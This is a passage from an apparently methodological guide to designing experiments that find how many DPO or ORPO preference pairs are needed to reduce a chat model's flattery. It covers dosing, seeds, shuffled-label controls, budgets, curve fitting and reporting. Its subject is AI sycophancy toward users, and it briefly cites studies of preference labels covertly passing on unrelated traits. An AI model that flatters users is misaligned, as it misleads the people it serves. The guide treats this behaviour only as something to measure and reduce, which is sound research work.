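The second row shows that an effect can be statistically significant and negligible at the same time.

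Singh and colleagues used this method to establish a negative result in reinforcement learning. They added a reward for the intermediate steps of a mathematical solution and compared it with rewarding only the final answer. Over 14 paired seeds, the extra reward with a low weight was equivalent to the simpler method within 3 points of accuracy. With a high weight, it lowered accuracy by 12.4 points. Reporting only that the low-weight version showed no significant gain would not have ruled out a 5-point gain.

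The DPO experiment with three seeds can't show that the two ways of choosing prompts are equivalent. Its 90% t interval for the difference runs from −0.008 to 0.055, so the two would count as equivalent only if a difference of 0.055, more than twice the measured gain, were too small to matter. Afrin and Shihab conclude that their experiment neither establishes a benefit nor rules out an important one.

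Showing equivalence often takes more seeds than showing a large effect. Suppose the differences between paired runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the equivalence margin is also 5 points. Even if the measured difference is exactly zero, the 90% interval is ±5.9 points with four seeds, which is too wide, and ±4.8 with five, which is just narrow enough. If the measured difference is 2 points, the developer needs ten seeds to show that the true difference is smaller than 5.

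## Designing a study that finds the number of pairs needed

A small team could run the experiment that the literature lacks by testing one narrow behaviour with several dataset sizes and several seeds at each size. In the plan below, the team trains a chat model not to flatter, using DPO and ORPO separately, on 0, 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 pairs. Suppose the starting model flatters on 60% of test prompts, and the team decides in advance that a fall of 20 percentage points counts as success.

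### The doses

Each dose of preference pairs is about three times the one before, so the doses are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Going from 30 pairs to 100 probably changes a model about as much as going from 1,000 to 3,000. With equal steps of 600 pairs, the lowest dose would be 600, which is more than the 400 pairs that were enough to change the tone of OpenAI's example model.

*Simple, robust and near optimal designs* (Holland-Letz and Kopp-Schneider, 2026) describes spacing doses by a fixed factor as common in dose-response experiments. More efficient layouts exist, and *Optimal experimental designs for dose–response studies with continuous endpoints* (2014), by the same two statisticians, explains the theory behind them. But those layouts usually depend on the true shape of the curve and often use only a few distinct doses. Nobody knows the shape of the curve for flattery, so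 fixed-factor spacing is the safer start.

The top of the range, 3,000 pairs, is harder to justify. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) trained five models with DPO on 500 to 5,000 pairs from a general dialogue dataset and compared each with a fixed competitor. On average, they won 31% of comparisons with 500 pairs, 34% with 1,000, 51% with 2,500 and 61% with 5,000, so general quality was still improving beyond 3,000 pairs. Changing one habit should take fewer pairs, but if the flattery rate is still falling between 1,000 and 3,000, the developer should add a dose of 10,000.

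### Nested subsets and fresh draws

One way to choose the pairs for each dose is to use nested subsets, so that the 100-pair set contains the 30-pair set, the 300-pair set contains both, and so on. Neighbouring doses then differ only in the added pairs, which gives a smooth curve. But if the first 30 pairs are unusually good, every larger dose includes them too, and the developer can't detect this from the curve. Kaplan's harmful-advice series used nested subsets.

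If the developer draws a new random sample of preference pairs for each dataset size, chance differences between the samples add scatter to the results. This scatter can hide a real difference between the effects of 100 and 300 pairs, so the developer needs more runs.

A combination avoids most of both problems. For each seed, the developer shuffles the whole pool and takes the first 30 pairs, the first 100, and so on. Within a seed, each larger dose contains the smaller ones, and different seeds use different draws. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026), a study of SFT followed by DPO, also changed the sample and the training order together in each of its three seeds. The spread between such runs includes both sources of variation, but the developer can't tell how much comes from each.

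Separating variation between datasets from variation between seeds takes a crossed design, with several seeds run on each of several datasets. In *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) used SFT to pass coding ability from one model to another through single-word answers on unrelated topics. They built five datasets from scratch, each with a newly trained teacher, and ran three training seeds on each. The gain over a matched control averaged 4.8 points, with a standard deviation of 0.83 points across the dataset averages. However, their main dataset had 5,664 examples, and results from sets of 30 pairs should vary much more.

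The pool of preference pairs should be larger than the largest dose. If the largest dose is 3,000 pairs and the pool holds only 3,000, two draws of 300 share about 10% of their pairs, two draws of 1,000 share about a third, and every draw of 3,000 is the same set. Results at high doses would then look more stable partly because the runs share data.

### Passes, steps and the learning rate

The study needs two training schedules because no single one keeps both the number of passes and the number of updates constant. With ten pairs to a batch, they look like this:

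| Pairs | Updates in three passes | Passes in 300 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9 | 100 |
| 100 | 30 | 30 |
| 300 | 90 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 3 |
| 3,000 | 900 | 1 |

When every model trains for three passes over its pairs, 30 pairs may fail to reduce flattery simply because nine updates hardly change the weights. When every model gets 300 updates instead, 30 pairs may fail because the model has memorised them after 100 passes. If flattery falls as the number of pairs rises under both schedules, the number of distinct pairs matters. If it falls only under the three-pass schedule, the developer needs more training rather than more data.

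Earlier experiments disagree about whether repetition can replace distinct examples. It could not do so at all in one set of SFT runs by Clarke and colleagues. Friedman, Harnad and Shi (2026), in *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning*, found that it could in small models trained from scratch to learn a word-order rule. Ten passes over 4,000 sentences gave about the same accuracy as four passes over 10,000, which is the same total amount of training.

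Because the best learning rate can change with the number of updates, the developer tries three rates for each method at 30, 300 and 3,000 pairs, using prompts that are not in the final test. For 100 and 1,000 pairs, the developer uses the geometric mean of the neighbouring rates, because a sudden change in learning rate between two dataset sizes could look like a threshold in the data. All 300-update runs use the rate for 1,000 pairs, so that only the number of distinct pairs varies.

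### Controls

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| The untrained model | The model was already this candid |
| The same pairs with half the labels reversed at random | Any training on these prompts and answers would have reduced flattery |
| SFT on the chosen answers alone | Imitation was enough, and the rejected answers added nothing |
| An equal number of unrelated pairs | Any preference training would have reduced flattery |

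The shuffled-label control keeps the text and the amount of training the same but removes most of the information about which answer is better. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) used one for this reason, with a training method other than DPO.

Another experiment by Galatolo and Beloucif shows why the starting model isn't enough as the only baseline. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model with DPO on pairs labelled by a small classifier. The trained model won 71% of comparisons with its starting model and lost 19%, but it won only 48% and lost 43% against a model trained on the same pairs with random labels. Much of its apparent gain over the starting model may therefore have had little to do with the labels, although this comparison is indirect.

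Shuffling can also help identify the cause of a side effect. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) describes training in which each human-written response had a weight based on people's preferences. The researchers randomly reassigned the weights ten times in each of four settings. Compared with equal weighting, all forty reassignments made human-written text less likely, by at least as much as the real weights did, so unequal weighting alone was enough to cause that side effect. However, the real weights raised the preference margin more than any reassignment did.

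In the flattery study, the developer should reverse exactly half the labels, because deciding at random whether to reverse each of the 30 pairs could easily leave 18 favouring the same kind of answer. Even with an exact split, the control isn't neutral for ORPO, whose imitation term trains the model on candid answers to half the prompts and flattering answers to the rest. This may pull a 60% flattery rate towards 50%.

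Reversing every label is an optional extra test. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) tested whether preference labels could pass on a liking for an animal. With DPO, the trained models beat a control in 80% of comparisons for cats, 96% for lions and 44% for pandas. With reversed labels, the figures were 2%, 4% and 28%. The direction of the labels clearly mattered for cats and lions, but the evidence for pandas is weak.

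The SFT control should match the ORPO run in everything except the contrast term. The comparison with DPO is looser because DPO usually needs a different learning rate.

Unrelated pairs are the hardest control to build. They should come from the same writers as the flattery pairs, because Blank and colleagues found that a difference between writers can itself change sycophancy. Answer length also matters. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) compared SFT runs with control runs on computer code. When the amount of text was equal, the code runs had 2.6 to 2.7 times fewer updates, and when the number of updates was equal, they had 2.5 to 2.7 times more text. These two versions of the control changed the weights differently. Choosing unrelated pairs with answers about as long as those in the flattery pairs avoids most of this problem.

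### The number of seeds

The main comparison is between real and shuffled labels at 300 pairs and 300 updates. For each seed, both runs should use the same draw of pairs, the same starting adapter and the same data order. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) recommends separate random number streams for the parts of an experiment that the conditions share and the parts specific to each condition. Otherwise, one extra random draw in one condition can change the later draws in that run, so that the two runs no longer match.

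Let s_d be the standard deviation of the paired differences and Δ the smallest difference that would matter. The number of seeds needed for an 80% chance of detecting Δ at the 5% level is roughly

$$k \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2\left(\frac{s_d}{\Delta}\right)^2 \approx 7.8\left(\frac{s_d}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

The earlier example had 200 test prompts and a standard deviation of 5 points between runs, which gave differences with a standard deviation of 8.4 points. If 10 points is the smallest difference that matters, the formula gives 5.5, which rounds up to six seeds.

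Six seeds are too few, because the formula uses the normal distribution and the analysis will use a t-test. With six, the chance of detecting a 10-point difference is only about 64%. *Maximin Efficiencies under Treatment-Dependent Costs and Outcome Variances* notes that small samples need a correction that depends on the accepted rate of false positives. For a paired test at the 5% level, adding about two seeds is enough, for a total of eight. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 24 seeds, because halving Δ quadruples the main term.

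The value of 8.4 is a guess until the developer has results from some runs. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, studied this problem in reinforcement learning. A pilot with five runs underestimates the standard deviation by about 6% on average, and an error of 40% is not unusual. In their example, such an error reduced the planned number of seeds from 17 to 7. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs and more seeds than the formula gives.

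Twenty pilot runs would take a lot of compute here. The developer can instead run four seeds in every condition, pool the spread across conditions, and add seeds if the spread is larger than expected. The pooled figure is only approximate, because runs trained on 30 pairs probably vary more than runs trained on 3,000.

### Dividing the budget

The two schedules coincide at 1,000 pairs, so five doses make nine combinations of dose and schedule for each method.

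| Purpose | Conditions | Seeds | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning the learning rate | 3 rates × 3 doses × 2 methods | 1 | 18 |
| Dose series | 9 combinations × 2 methods | 8 | 144 |
| Shuffled labels, 300 pairs | 2 methods | 8 | 16 |
| Unrelated pairs, 300 pairs | 2 methods | 8 | 16 |
| SFT on the chosen answers, 300 pairs | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | | | 202 |

Each control trains for 300 updates, the same number as every run on that schedule. Running the controls at one dose instead of all five takes 160 fewer runs.

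A developer who can afford about 125 runs should keep eight seeds for the main comparison and use four everywhere else, which takes 126 runs. The curve for each method and schedule is still based on 20 runs. Any remaining money is best spent on the doses either side of the point where flattery has fallen by 20 points, since more runs at 30 or 3,000 pairs do little to locate that point.

Medical researchers have worked out how to divide money between runs and test prompts. In a cluster randomised trial, whole clinics receive a treatment and researchers measure several patients in each. A training run corresponds to a clinic and a test prompt to a patient. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives the number of patients per clinic that makes the result most precise for a fixed budget. In terms of runs and prompts, it is

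$$m = \frac{\sigma_{\text{within}}}{\sigma_{\text{between}}}\sqrt{\frac{\text{cost of one run}}{\text{cost of one test answer}}}$$

At a flattery rate of 30%, the standard deviation of single answers within a run is √(0.3 × 0.7), or about 46 points. If the standard deviation between runs is 5 points, and a run costs 400 times as much as generating and judging one answer, the best number of prompts, m, is about 183, which supports using 200. If the standard deviation between runs were only 2 points, about 460 prompts would be best.

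As the variance formula showed, extra prompts can't make up for too few runs. *Sample size determination for external pilot cluster randomised trials* has an example of the same limit, with clinics in place of runs and patients in place of prompts. With 14 clinics and a target error of 10 percentage points, 51 patients per clinic are enough if 10% of the variance lies between clinics, but no number of patients is enough if 15% does.

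More efficient testing has a similar limit. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to divide a fixed number of answers between different tasks and repeated attempts at the same task. On a programming benchmark, this method narrowed the confidence interval by a median of 30.6% compared with random sampling. The same improvement in the flattery study would reduce the standard deviation due to testing from 3.2 points to 2.2, but the total standard deviation for one run would fall only from 6.0 to 5.5.

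### Fitting the curve and finding the threshold

A logistic curve in the logarithm of the dose has the S-shape that the toy model predicts. Written in terms of the dose d, the flattery rate is

$$R(d) = R_0 - \frac{A}{1 + (D/d)^h}$$

R₀ is the rate before training, A is the largest fall that training can produce, D is the dose that gives half of that fall, and h is the steepness. As d approaches zero the rate approaches R₀, so the untrained model fits into the curve even though zero has no logarithm. Average flattery has fallen by T points at the dose

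$$d_T = D\left(\frac{T}{A - T}\right)^{1/h}$$

As an invented example, suppose the fit gives A = 45 points, D = 180 pairs and h = 1.2. The average fall then reaches 20 points at about 150 pairs, but about half of all runs at that dose show a smaller fall. If the standard deviation between runs is 5 points, the average fall must be 26.4 points for nine in ten runs to exceed 20, which takes about 240 pairs. Because the definition of a threshold dose requires a reliable effect, 240 is the better answer.

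The developer computes a confidence interval for the threshold with the seed-clustered bootstrap, keeping each seed's runs at all doses together and refitting the curve after each redraw. Some refitted curves will never reach a 20-point fall. These should count as "above 3,000", because discarding them would make the threshold look lower and more certain than it is. With eight seeds, the interval will still be somewhat too narrow.

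The logistic curve can't describe a model that gets worse after too much training. If flattery rises again at 3,000 pairs, the developer should report that and estimate the threshold from the lower doses. In *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Je and Raffel (2025) removed such declines by replacing any score that fell at a larger dataset size with the best score from a smaller one. That makes sense for a developer who would use the smaller dataset instead, but in a study of dose it would hide over-optimisation.

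### Sudden jumps and gradual rises

The claim that a behaviour "switches on" at a certain number of pairs needs a separate test. Friedman and colleagues ran such a test for the Tolerance Principle, a theory of child language learning. It predicts that a learner will adopt a rule from N examples only if no more than N/ln N of them are exceptions. For 16 sentences the limit is 5.8, and in an earlier study, 14-month-old infants learned a rule with five exceptions but not with six.

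Friedman and colleagues trained many copies of a small language model on data with different shares of exceptions. They fitted one straight line to the accuracies for shares below the predicted limit and another to those for shares above it, then tested the gap between the lines with a t-test. They found no significant drop in any of the 12 tests, and accuracy declined gradually as exceptions increased. Their threshold is a share of exceptions, and their models had no preference training, so only the method applies to a series of runs with different numbers of preference pairs.

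With x as the logarithm of the dose, x* as the suspected jump and y as the log-odds of flattery, the two lines are

$$y = a + b\,(x - x^*) + H\,\big[c + e\,(x - x^*)\big]$$

H is 0 below the suspected jump and 1 above it, and c is the size of the jump. Log-odds are better than rates here because, in the toy model, steady progress in log-odds looks like a threshold in the rate.

Five doses are too few for this test, because each line would have only two or three doses to fit. If the first results suggest a jump between 100 and 300 pairs, the developer can add doses of 130, 170 and 230 with new seeds. The developer must choose x* before seeing those runs, because searching for the largest gap afterwards will usually find one. A non-significant gap doesn't prove that the rise is gradual, especially with few runs.

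Averaging across runs can also hide sudden changes. If each run drops abruptly from 60% flattery to 15%, but at a different number of pairs, the average falls smoothly. Halfway down, the standard deviation between runs would be about 22 points, compared with about 6 if each run fell gradually. A plot with one dot per run would show two separate groups.

### Predicting the number in advance

Je and Raffel tried to use 32 labelled examples to predict how much data a task needs. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 30 tasks, mostly classification and multiple-choice questions, using between 50 and 5,000 examples. The model's performance on some tasks improved with just 50 examples, while on others it hardly changed until the model was trained on many more.

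Their method takes 32 of the examples the model is least confident about and calculates how each would change the weights. If the changes point in similar directions, the task should need little data. They summarised each task's learning curve by the area under it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The similarity of the changes had a rank correlation of 0.675 with that area. Predictions of the area based on this similarity were wrong by 0.086 on average, compared with 0.124 to 0.133 for three other measures.

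An error of 0.086 in the area greatly changes the number of examples it implies. Under the curve that Je and Raffel fit, with dataset size on a log scale from 1 to 5,000, a task with an area of 0.80 reaches 90% of its possible improvement after about 270 examples. That number rises to about 700 for an area of 0.71 and falls to about 40 for an area of 0.89.

The predictions still saved work. Developers who followed them to reach 90% of the target performance would label about 700 more examples than necessary on average and need one extra training run. Labelling all 5,000 from the start would mean about 2,600 unnecessary labels, and adding data step by step would take five extra runs. The method did worse on two broad tests of knowledge, where the model stayed below 75% of human performance even after 10,000 examples.

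Applying this to preference pairs would mean replacing the SFT gradients with DPO gradients and calibrating the prediction on many behaviours with known curves. Those curves don't exist yet, so for now, training on 30 and 300 pairs is a more direct way to estimate the number needed.

If the study shows that more pairs are needed than people can label, Galatolo and Beloucif offer a partial solution. They trained a small classifier on a model's internal activations for 500 labelled pairs and used it to label 50,000 more. DPO on the larger set beat DPO on the 500 pairs in four of five models. In four of the five, DPO directly on labelled pairs overtook the classifier method somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 labelled pairs.

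### What to report

- the number of distinct pairs and distinct prompts, who wrote each side, and how the developer drew each subset
- passes, updates, batch size, and every learning rate tried
- the flattery rate of every run, along with the judge, its instructions and the sampling settings
- the main comparison and the smallest effect of interest, with a statement that the developer chose them in advance
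- the threshold dose, its interval and the size of fall it refers to
- the number of runs planned, completed and excluded, with the rule for exclusion
- scores on prompts with good work and on a general benchmark, to show any damage

Krishnamachari advises writing the rule for excluding runs before seeing any results, and never excluding a run because its outcome is poor. A run that crashes because a disk is full can be repeated, but a run in which the model starts producing gibberish is a result, and the report should include the share of such runs.

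### A version with ten runs

A developer who has only ten runs should use the same method, the same learning rate and 300 updates in all of them. Three exploratory runs, with 30, 300 and 3,000 pairs, show roughly where the effect begins. Six more runs use the smallest of those numbers that reached the 20-point target, each with a new seed and a newly drawn set of pairs. The tenth run uses the same number of pairs with shuffled labels.

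The analysis compares the six runs with the untrained model. It leaves out the exploratory run at that dose, because the dose was chosen for that run's good result. If runs differ by 5 points, the interval for the average fall is about ±6 points. Six successes out of six would put the success rate between 61% and 100%. The single shuffled run can reveal only a large artefact. The threshold is known only to within a factor of ten.

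Someone who has just 200 flattery pairs can use doses of 20, 60 and 200 instead. If only the full set changes the model's behaviour, all six repeat runs at that dose will have used the same pairs, so the result will apply only to that set.
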